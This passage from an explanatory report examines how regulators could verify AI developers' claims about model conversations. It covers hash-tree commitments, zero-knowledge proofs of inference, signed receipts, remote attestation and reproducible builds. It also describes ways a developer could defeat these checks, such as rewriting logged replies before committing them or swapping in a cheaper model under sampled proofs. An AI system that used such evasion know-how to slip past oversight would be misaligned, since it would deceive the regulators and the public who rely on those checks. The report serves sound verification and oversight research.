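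Researchers used the faulty data for about 19 months. They had no raw records to check it against, and some could not keep a copy. For *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) worked only on Facebook's servers, as their agreement required. They noted that Facebook had updated the dataset since first describing it and that they could not verify exactly what had changed. Two weeks after the conference where their paper appeared, they had to add a notice that its data covered only half of American users.

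In August 2021 Facebook released its Widely Viewed Content Report, a public account of the most popular posts on the platform. This allowed an outside researcher, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy, to find the error by comparing the report with the researchers' dataset. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) made the problem public that September. Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one was worried that Facebook was undermining them on purpose, as Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*. Persily called the error "a fundamental breach of promises", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

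For at least one study, the error did less damage than people feared. In their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) used the dataset to estimate what share of clicks on Facebook went to fake news. When they repeated the work with corrected data in an addendum, the estimate for December 2018 fell from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. Data from a representative panel of internet users put the share at 2.5 per cent.

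Most of the gap came from a rule that Facebook had disclosed from the start. The dataset contained only links with at least 100 public shares, and people who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links. The researchers wanted to know about all clicks but had data only on clicks on popular links, so the fifth condition failed.

The original study by Allen and colleagues also contained a clue that users were missing from Facebook's data. They applied the same 100-share rule to the independent panel and got 7 per cent, three points below the Facebook figure. Other differences between the sources, such as how many people used phones, might have explained the gap, but it closed once Facebook restored the missing users.

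Other projects may have fared worse. One researcher told The New York Times that the error had completely destroyed some of them. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a later study of the same data, traces most of the differences it found between groups of countries to other quirks in how the dataset was put together, including a gap in India's figures for 2019.

No check on the researchers' computations would have revealed that users were missing. Their programs could run correctly on the dataset, and the results could reach them unaltered, even though half of the American users had been left out. If Facebook's preparation code dropped those users, even a proof that Facebook had run the code faithfully would not have exposed the error. Someone had to read the code to see whether it excluded users, or compare its output with figures from another source.

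Regulators can arrange such comparisons. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database and to publish totals in a separate report. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025, counting actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms. YouTube's database entries showed 0.17 million such actions outside advertising, while its report gave 29.95 million. LinkedIn's figures were 0.15 million and 4.01 million.

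A mismatch that large means one figure is wrong or the two count different things, but it does not show which figure to believe. Matching figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both may come from the same faulty log. Giglietto was lucky that whatever removed half of the users from one of Facebook's products did not also remove them from the other.

### Lies, errors and selective truth

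A developer can arrive at an answer of 10 in different ways. Someone at the developer may know the count is 40 and report 10, which is a lie. A program may drop 30 conversations without anyone noticing, which is an error. The staff may notice that "substantive help" has a strict and a generous reading and pick the one that gives 10. Or the regulator may have let the developer choose the period, and the developer chose a quarter in which the count really was 10.

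Facebook did something close to the last of these with the same series of reports that exposed its error. Giglietto used the report for the second quarter of 2021. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021), Facebook had already prepared a report for the first quarter and shelved it. The most viewed link in that report, seen by nearly 54 million Americans, was a news story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story was factual, but opponents of vaccination often use such stories to mislead.

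A Facebook spokesperson said the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" before publishing. The New York Times reported that executives had worried about looking bad. Both may be true, and the spokesperson nearly admitted this, saying, "We're guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company." Even if every number in the published report was correct, readers relying on it would have missed the quarter that embarrassed the company.

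To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what people in the company knew and when they made their choices. A draft reply containing the number 40, or a batch of deletions just after the regulator's question arrived, would point to a lie. An error is more likely if the bug predates the question and the company's managers relied on the same wrong figure. An inaccuracy that made the company look worse, as Facebook's did, is also weak evidence of an error, although a company that tampers with data may misjudge the effect.

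A developer's interpretation of "substantive help" looks convenient when its internal reports define the term more broadly than its answer does. An unrepresentative period is the easiest problem to expose because the regulator can ask about the neighbouring quarters, although it has to trust those answers too. Almost everything else an investigator would want is in the developer's files or its employees' memories, out of reach of a regulator that can only ask questions.

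The regulator may therefore have to treat all four cases alike, at least at first. It cannot safely base a decision on the figure of 10 in any of them. If it excused errors, developers that lied could claim to have made one, and all developers would have less reason to check their counts. The EU's rule that negligence is enough for a fine fits this reasoning better than California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

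The argument is weaker for the size of the penalty. Regulators should want companies to report their own mistakes, as TikTok and the company behind OnlyFans did. And a developer that reads an undefined term narrowly can fairly put some of the blame on whoever wrote the question. A regulator could demand the same recount in every case and consider motive only when setting the fine, if it has any evidence of motive by then.

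## Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can most easily doctor its log after the regulator's question arrives, because it then knows exactly which records to change. If it has already published a commitment to the log, a value that fixes the data without revealing them, anyone can detect a later change. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed its answer from the committed log, without revealing any conversation.

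### A hash tree over 100 million conversations

The developer could commit to its log using a hash tree, or Merkle tree, which would let the regulator check later that one conversation belonged to the log without needing all the others. If the developer instead published a single hash of the whole file, the regulator would need every conversation to make that check.

The developer hashes each conversation separately, which gives 100 million 32-byte hashes. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 50 million. It repeats this until one hash remains, the root, and publishes the root and the number of conversations. The tree needs 27 levels above the conversations, because doubling 26 times gives only 67 million places. The 27th doubling gives about 134 million, and dummy entries fill the spare places.

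Suppose the regulator later asks for conversation number 61,000,000. The developer sends the conversation and the 27 hashes that sit beside its path up the tree, one from each level. The regulator hashes the conversation, joins the result to the first of the 27 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the published root, the conversation was in the log. An altered conversation would produce a different root. The 27 hashes take up 27 × 32 = 864 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text.

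The developer should also add a long random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who received a neighbour's hash could guess the text of a short conversation, hash the guess and check for a match. Each record needs to include the text, the model version, the time and the monitoring software's flag. If the flags were left out of the tree, the developer could commit to every conversation and still shorten the list of 2,000 afterwards.

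### Why the timing matters

If the developer publishes a root every hour instead of at the end of each quarter, it has at most an hour to edit its records rather than up to three months, so it would have to decide which replies to rewrite before anyone had asked about them. It could probably guess that a regulator will ask about biological weapons, and run software that immediately rewrites embarrassing replies. But employees would have to write that software and keep it running all year. With quarterly publication, one person could edit 30 records in an afternoon after the question arrived.

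The developer might also keep two versions of its log and give different roots to different people. Web security has dealt with a similar problem for the certificates that websites use to prove who they are. A wrongly issued certificate can let a criminal impersonate a bank. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the body that writes internet standards, describes public logs that store certificates in hash trees. The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't change or remove any without detection. As a log grows, the operator can prove that the new tree contains everything in the old one. In an earlier draft of the specification, Laurie notes that people can compare roots to detect a log that shows them different things. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) adds signatures from outside parties, who verify that the log operates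 correctly and may keep a copy of it.

An AI developer could post its hourly roots to a log of this kind, with the regulator and a few independent bodies signing each one. Certificates are public, so a bank can search the logs for any that someone else obtained in its name, but an AI developer would publish only hashes of its conversations. Outsiders could tell that no record had changed since the commitment, but they could not spot a record that was false from the start.

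### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets the regulator check the count without reading the flagged conversations. The root would also let the regulator check it by reading them, but the arrangement is meant to avoid that. The developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. Both know the root, the agreed program and the answer, but only the developer knows the log. The developer claims that it holds a log with this root and that the program gives 10 when run on that log.

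The developer first turns the program into equations. For a count they are simple. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the monitoring software flagged conversation *i* and 0 if it did not, and let *h*ᵢ be 1 if the model gave substantive help and 0 if it did not. A running total starts at *s*₀ = 0 and follows

*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₋₁ + *f*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

for every conversation up to number 100 million. The last total is the answer. Further equations require each *f*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ to come from a record whose hashes lead to the published root. If the log contains 40 conversations with help, no list of totals can end in 10 without breaking at least one equation.

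The regulator can't check hundreds of millions of equations about data it isn't allowed to see. The developer therefore encodes the values as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5. It builds them so that two of the polynomials are identical if every equation holds and differ if even one fails. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. So if the regulator compares them at a point picked at random from *q* possible numbers, the chance that a false claim passes is at most *d*/*q*. With a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁴ possible numbers, that chance is less than 1 in 10²⁸.

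The developer must commit to its polynomials before the regulator picks the random point, because a developer that knew the point could prepare false polynomials that agree there. The developer then reveals the values at that point, and the regulator checks them against the commitment. In most recent systems, the random point comes from a hash of the developer's own commitments, so the proof is a single file that anyone can check years later. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the log from the few values it reveals.

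Two properties make such a proof useful to a regulator. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines "knowledge soundness" to mean that if the verifier accepts, the prover must hold data that make the statement true. A developer whose committed log gives a count of 40 therefore can't get the verifier to accept a proof that the count is 10, except by extraordinary luck or by breaking the cryptography. "Zero knowledge" means that the exchange reveals only that the statement is true, so a regulator who receives a valid proof that the count is 10 learns nothing else about the conversations. If the developer adds random noise to its answers to protect users, the same kind of proof can show that it drew the noise honestly.

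A sound proof shows that the developer ran the agreed program and reported the result unaltered, which are two of the five conditions for a reliable answer.

### Audits of hidden models and data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) combines commitments and proofs into a complete audit protocol called ZkAudit. A company publishes commitments to its training data and model weights, along with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider can then send the company any program that reads the data or weights. The company runs it and publishes the result, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data or weights.

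The audits tested were fairly cheap. Checking whether a film recommender was pushing an item down its rankings cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 per cent and $10.59 for one within 1 per cent. Checking about a thousand flower photographs for copies of someone else's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations, cost $8,456. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes another system that lets a company prove it trained a simple model under fairness constraints without revealing the model or its training data.

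These were small models. Proving one training step on a single image took Waiwitlikhit and colleagues up to 328 seconds, though anyone could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. They acknowledged that ZkAudit does not protect against someone manipulating the data before the audit, the weakness that matters most to a regulator.

### The largest proofs so far

Language models are harder because they are much larger and because AI companies normally run them with rounded decimals, while proof systems work with whole numbers and need exact results. The rounding can change with the software or with how many requests the machine handles at once, and a tiny difference can change the next word and everything after it. Most provers therefore convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and prove what that version does.

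Progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues described a system in *zkGPT* that could prove a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. A single H100, a common AI chip, proved about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. That took 70 to 95 times as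 much chip time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof of the same model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

The same month, *Sable* (Solberg 2026) proved all the steps of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens at a time, while Anthropic measured FlashProve on 1,024. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model's weights, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

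| System | Model | Proving time | What the proof hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | The weights |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds for one run, without a GPU | The weights |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | The weights |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge |

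The whole-number versions do not always match the original models. Solberg's version picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. FlashProve's version differs from the original 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. To prove what it had told its users, a developer would have to serve them the whole-number version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking the model as companies run it, allowing for rounding and proving only a random sample of the computation. The sampling is meant to catch a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check would therefore not catch a developer that changes a helpful answer into a refusal, since that may take only a few words.

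Regulators also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's designers proved its central guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The verifier's code matters most for the truth of an answer, because a sound verifier would reject false claims even if the prover's code were faulty. A fault in the prover's code could still leak secrets or make a proof fail.

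### What it would cost to prove the count

The amount of computation needed for a proof for the worked question depends on who decides what counts as substantive help. If the developer's reviewers labelled every flagged conversation before the commitment, the program only has to add up labels, and most of the proving work is hashing. The developer can put each conversation's flag, label and text hash in a short entry, so the program never reads the text. The 100 million entries and the tree above them need about 200 million hashes. Solberg puts the main part of a proof at 2.8 microseconds per hash on one GPU, or about nine minutes in total. A finished proof would take longer, but the cost would be trivial for a large company.

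The proof is only as reliable as the labels. If a reviewer had marked 30 helpful replies as refusals, the developer could still produce a valid proof that the count was 10. The regulator could instead require an agreed AI model to read and judge each flagged conversation. The proof would then have to cover the judging model's entire computation.

Even this now looks affordable. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 GPU could prove 2,000 verdicts in about five hours if each conversation fitted into 1,024 tokens. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a text, which is enough for a "yes" or a "no". Sable's figures imply that proving the same number of verdicts on conversations of 4,096 tokens would take about 51 hours on one GPU and cost $128. The mismatch between whole-number and ordinary models would hardly matter, because the regulator could choose the whole-number version as its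 judge from the start.

Neither system can do this job yet, because both assume a verifier who knows the prompt and the reply. Someone would have to extend them to keep the conversation hidden and link it to the hash tree. ZkAudit did both for smaller models, so the obstacle is probably engineering effort. The judge could also be wrong about what counts as help, and a proof would not catch its mistakes.

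This method is well suited to an occasional question about 2,000 conversations. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge audits suit on-demand checks, where the verifier wants to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence it can recheck. It finds sampling better for constant, high-volume checks, and hardware-based evidence better where the verifier is willing to trust the hardware.

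### Checking a large dataset with few samples

Some questions are about how a log's entries are distributed, such as whether a few accounts produce most of the traffic. Computer scientists have developed interactive proofs for such questions. The verifier looks at a small random sample and questions a prover who knows the whole dataset.

In *Verifying The Unseen* (2022), Herman and Rothblum show that help from an untrusted prover can reduce the number of samples a verifier needs to estimate how many different values occur in the data, or how evenly the data are spread across them. If there are *N* possible values, a verifier working alone needs about *N*/log *N* samples, but with the prover's help it needs only about √*N*. For 100 million accounts, that means roughly 10,000 samples instead of several million, ignoring constant factors. As *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution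 Properties* explains, the verifier will very probably reject a claim that is far from correct, no matter how the prover cheats. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024), Herman and Rothblum extend the approach to a very broad class of claims, assuming the prover cannot find two inputs with the same hash.

A simple example shows how an untrusted prover can help. Suppose a developer claims that most of its traffic comes from a few accounts. The regulator secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the developer the account number from a randomly drawn conversation, and on tails it sends a number picked at random from the full list of accounts. The developer has to say how the coin landed. If a few accounts dominate, the developer can usually tell, because a busy account probably came from a conversation. If traffic is spread evenly, the two cases look the same and the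 developer can only guess. After a few dozen rounds, the regulator knows whether to believe the claim.

This works only if the regulator draws the conversations itself. If the developer supplied them, it would recognise them and pass every round. Herman and Rothblum's methods also assume that the verifier can take its own random samples of the relevant data. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, call the need for √*N* such samples "deeply unrealistic" in many situations, since the prover is often the verifier's only source of data. They show that for some claims, including the claim that data are far from evenly spread, a fixed number of samples is enough however large *N* is.

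Because so few samples are needed, the regulator could reasonably get them from a commitment. After the developer published the commitment's root, the regulator would choose record numbers at random and ask the developer to open those records. The developer couldn't influence the choice. But the sample would represent the committed log, which may differ from the conversations users actually had.

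These methods are also much too coarse for the worked question. The model helped in only 40 of the 100 million conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.004 such conversations on average. Changing 30 records barely alters the overall shape of the log, and interactive proofs of this kind are designed to accept claims that are approximately right.

### A valid proof about a false log

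Suppose the developer's software rewrites the 30 replies as refusals before each hourly commitment. The tree then records the false replies, the agreed program counts 10 helpful conversations, and the proof passes every check. The regulator may be worse off than with no proof, because officials are likely to trust the count of 10 more when it comes with one. Better proof systems cannot solve this problem, because a proof covers only the committed records. The regulator needs other evidence that those records match what users saw.

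Proofs about the model's replies could help regulators detect fabricated records. If the developer had to prove that its committed model produced each logged reply, it would struggle to do so for a refusal its staff had made up. At FlashProve's speed, proving all 100 million conversations at 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 30 years, or a thousand of them 11 days. The developer could instead prove only the 2,000 flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. According to the published account of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Such proofs would also help show that the records come from the right model.

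These proofs wouldn't stop every forgery. Models usually choose among several likely next words at random, and FlashProve does not check that choice. The model refused in nearly all the other flagged conversations, so an invented refusal could look plausible. Sable is stricter because it ties the random choices to a number that the user's software supplies. Even then, the developer could replace the user's request with a harmless one, run the model on it and log the genuine reply. Proofs about logged replies also can't reveal a conversation that the developer left out of the log.

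Receipts address both problems. Each time the model replies, the developer would send the user's software a signed receipt with the record's number, the time and a hash of the conversation. The holder could later require the developer to show that the same record is in the tree. Certificate logs already issue signed timestamps that work this way, and under the IETF specification, a log's failure to prove that it contains the matching entry is evidence of misbehavior.

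Song rejects signed receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This is a fair criticism of receipts that identify the model behind a reply, because the developer can sign a false one. It applies less to receipts for logged conversations, because the user can use the signature as evidence against the developer. If the logged record is missing or its hash doesn't match the receipt, the developer can't deny having issued the receipt.

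The bigger difficulty is that users who got help with a biological weapon will not volunteer their receipts, though voluntary receipts would still expose large, careless omissions. If half of all users were missing, as in Facebook's American data, checking 20 randomly chosen receipts would reveal the omission with a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent.

An independent body could catch the 30 missing conversations only if users' software automatically deposited receipts with it. If the software deposited a random 1 per cent of receipts, the body would have about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 30. At 10 per cent, the chance would be about 96 per cent, and with every receipt the body would find all 30. The receipts contain only hashes, so they need not reveal what anyone wrote. However, the developer often makes the users' app, which could quietly fail to deposit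 receipts for certain conversations. The scheme would be more convincing if a phone's operating system or a web browser deposited the receipts.

Cloud companies could also hold receipts, since many businesses reach AI models through them, but they may not keep the necessary records. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, does not log requests by default. The regulator would also need to match individual records rather than just compare totals, because dropped connections and repeated requests would easily hide a gap of 30 in 100 million.

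When a user asks a developer to delete a conversation, the developer can erase the text and leave its hash in the tree. This keeps the commitment valid, but the agreed program can no longer read the model's reply. A dishonest developer could falsely claim that 30 users had asked for deletion. The regulator should require proof of each request and ask how many of the flagged conversations are no longer readable.

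Receipts also can't cover a developer's internal use of its models, because the conversations are held by employees or automated agents and no outsider receives a reply. To check records of that use, the regulator would need evidence from the machines themselves, such as remote attestation.

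## Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip in the developer's machine signs a report on the software the machine has loaded, and the regulator can check this report from a distance. In the worked question, the report could show that the machine had loaded the agreed counting program rather than a lookalike that always prints 10.

The chips that produce these reports usually also provide a secure enclave, a protected place where a program runs. Attestation gives an outsider evidence about the program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* treats isolation and remote attestation as separate properties of the same hardware. A regulator would normally want both. Without attestation, it would have only the developer's word for which program the enclave was running. Attestation could show which program a machine had loaded, but if no enclave protected that program, the operator might later alter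 it in memory.

### From the chip to the source code

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the IETF, sets out the general scheme. It starts with a secret key inside the chip. The chip can generate the key itself, or the manufacturer can generate it elsewhere and copy it in. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key to confirm that the secret key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who obtained the secret key could sign false reports about which software a machine had loaded, so the regulator has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and guarded the keys in its factory.

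The machine then hashes its software layer by layer as it starts. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a small program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and then runs it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which can then hash an application. An altered layer can't falsify its own hash, because the layer beneath has already recorded it. Nothing checks the first program, so the regulator has to trust the manufacturer. The regulator also has to trust whoever wrote the other lower layers, since a faulty bootloader could record the right hash for the wrong operating system.

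Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses hashes like these in its Nitro Enclaves service, for example. AWS's *set up attestation* lists six measurements for each enclave. One is a hash of the file the enclave starts from, another covers the core of the operating system, and a third covers the application. If the developer changed one letter of the counting program inside that file, the first and third hashes would change.

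The hashes cover only what the enclave loads at the start. The conversation log arrives later, so the report covers it only if the program hashes the log and adds the result. Likewise, if the enclave started with only a general tool for running scripts, the hashes would identify the tool but not the script that did the counting.

According to AWS, the signature on Nitro comes from the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. AWS's published format lets the program in the enclave add up to 1,024 bytes of its own data to the report, which is more than enough for a count and a hash of the log. The regulator has to trust AWS, because AWS designed the system, keeps its keys and hosts the machine. This might be acceptable when the developer is an AWS customer, but it would be a poor arrangement if the developer were Amazon.

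A developer could run the agreed program honestly once, keep the genuine report, and send it again a year later. To prevent this, the regulator sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it along with the hashes. If a report contains that number, the chip must have signed the report after the regulator sent the number. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report can be much older than the signature, so the program should also do its counting after the number arrives. For this check, the regulator has to trust only its own random numbers, but it has to use them, since nonces are optional on Nitro.

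The regulator next compares the hashes with expected values. If the developer supplied those values, a match shows only that the machine loaded what the developer chose. The regulator can instead calculate the values itself or ask an independent body to do it. It can also hand the whole comparison to a specialist, but it must then rely on the specialist's competence and honesty.

### Reproducible builds

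An expected hash is useful only if the regulator knows what the software behind it does. People read and write source code, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the file of instructions that the machine runs. The attestation report contains a hash of the binary. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different binaries, for instance because the compiler includes the name of the folder it worked in. The hashes then differ completely, so the regulator can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden change.

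The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code can recreate the binary bit for bit. With such a build, the regulator could read the source code, compile it and compute the expected hash. If several outsiders do this and get the same hash, the regulator does not have to rely on any one of them.

Making a build reproducible is demanding but practical. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes how the Go programming language team removed ten sources of variation from its toolchain, the compiler and related programs. Since August 2023, the toolchain has come out identical no matter which computer builds it. An outside developer, Andrew Ayer, has rebuilt more than 2,672 versions, and every one matched. Go programs that call C code can still vary, because the C compiler becomes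 part of the build. An enclave's starting file usually contains an operating system as well as the counting program, so the regulator would need the whole file to be reproducible.

The Reproducible Builds project promises "certainty that software is genuine", a fair claim about the step from source code to binary. Somebody still has to read the source code and notice if, say, it skips conversations above a certain length. The regulator also has to trust the compiler, because one that inserted the same hidden change for everybody would still produce matching binaries.

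### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to a case in which a developer wants to keep its model secret and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret. Both want to run the test without having to trust the other to operate the machine. The design's three protocols all begin the same way. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that includes the public key. The two sides check this attestation and then encrypt their material so that only that enclave can read it.

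The first protocol, which is optional, prepares the model. Enclaves can have too little memory for a large model, so the software compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The attestation binds the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues argue that outsiders can then accept an audit of the compressed model as an approximate audit of the original. The attestation shows that the compressed model came from the original, but the two may still behave differently.

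The second protocol runs the audit. The developer sends the compressed model, and the auditor sends its test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests and produces an attestation, which should tie the score to the hashes of the model and the audit material. Schnabl and colleagues' text describes it this way, but their step-by-step listing puts only the hashes into the attestation and publishes the score separately. Software that followed the listing would leave the score unsigned, and whoever controlled the network connection could change it. To fix this, the software only has to add the score to the signed data, but a regulator would need to check for this sort of error.

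The third protocol is for users. The enclave fetches the earlier attestations, checks that the developer has loaded the model they describe, and shuts down if the hashes do not match. Each reply then comes with an attestation that links the model, the audit score, the user's prompt and the reply. A user who received a dangerous answer could take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues leave out details such as protection against old reports, which a working system would need.

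### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The first contains multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, the second contains news articles to summarize, and the third tests whether the model replies to provocative messages with toxic text. They repeated the tests on ordinary processors (CPUs) without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits per weight.

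| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

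The enclave made little difference to the results. With 500 prompts, chance alone can easily move the accuracy score by two percentage points, about the size of the gaps between the three CPU runs. The GPU run scored higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its uncompressed model and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

In the table, the enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Their summary puts the factor at 21.7, but that comes from dividing the $2.61 price of an ordinary CPU by the GPU's price. The enclave was also about 110 times slower, needing 15 hours for 100,000 tokens that the GPU could handle in about eight minutes.

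Most of that gap comes from using a CPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine and leave half its cores outside the enclave. They expect that a GPU with built-in support for enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. This forecast is plausible because the GPU would remove the main cause of the delay.

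They also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a regulator that distrusted one manufacturer could rely on the report from another's hardware. But each extra enclave would hold a copy of the secret model and test questions, so a flaw in any of them could leak both. If the audit counted conversations instead, the private logs would face the same added risk.

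### How ready the technology is

The parts for such a system are on sale, but AI companies do not yet offer regulators a finished product. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as of May 2026. Google and AWS rented out machines with enclaves, but none of the four offered attestation with its AI models' replies. Ansari rates this form of attestation "near-term", meaning two to three years away, and attributes its absence more to product decisions than to missing technology. Three of the companies had tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results cryptographically, so a regulator that received them would have to trust the sender.

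Ansari estimates that certificates for individual replies are five to ten years away. This looks too pessimistic, because Schnabl and colleagues' third protocol already specifies them in some detail. Ansari gives the same estimate for zero-knowledge proofs, but published it two months before FlashProve appeared.

In an earlier study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) is more doubtful about attesting all the work that AI chips do. Ansari says this still needs research before regulators could rely on it, partly because the GPU enclaves reviewed in the study did not support work spread over several GPUs. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs. This objection hardly affects the worked question, because a count of 2,000 conversations fits on one machine.

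Similar differences explain why other accounts disagree about whether enclaves are ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says enclave-based oversight has limited reach because most enclave systems still run on CPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says GPU support, mainly from NVIDIA, has made enclaves practical for AI. A regulator needs only a CPU to add up labels, but it would want GPU support before asking every machine that serves a large model to attest its software.

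In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. They think hardware could support private but verifiable reports on the data and computing power used to build a model, and on how the model is later used. They also list unsolved problems, including resisting physical tampering, protecting trade secrets, cost, and the long lead time for changing chips.

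The importance of tampering depends on who is likely to try it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates how well attesting a model's replies protects against different kinds of cheaters, including a "deployer", who runs the model for users, and a "fine-tuner", who alters it with further training.

| Who is cheating | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
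| Developer | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Deployer | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| User | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The company in the worked question both trains and runs its model, but the dispute concerns records from running it, so the deployer row fits best. Of the 20 oversight methods in the study, 17 are inadequate against a state-level deployer, and three, including attestation, give partial protection. A state might compromise the manufacturer's keys, which an ordinary company would find much harder.

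These ratings are rough. A method that stops a medium-capability deployer ought to stop a weaker one too, yet the table shows a lower score for the weaker one. They also rest on the assumption that companies have turned attestation into a working product. A second person checked the separate readiness ratings for seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five, so another expert might well rate some entries in the table differently.

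Ansari's earlier study argues for a more useful standard, under which protection against companies only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle address. Against states, the aim would be for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. By this standard, attestation could already be useful against a developer that wants to avoid reporting an embarrassing number but would not risk breaking into its own chips.

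### Attesting the count

For the worked question, the regulator and the developer would first agree on the source code of the counting program, and an independent body would compute the expected hashes. The developer would load the program into an enclave, and the regulator would send a random number. The program would read the log, count the conversations in which the model gave substantive help, and compute the root of the log's hash tree. The signed report would contain the software's hashes, the random number, the root and the count.

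If the program counts 40, the developer can't change the number to 10 without invalidating the signature. The developer could send nothing and claim that the machine had broken down, but the regulator would notice the missing answer. The report therefore shows that the agreed program ran and that nobody changed its result, provided that the links from the chip to the source code are sound.

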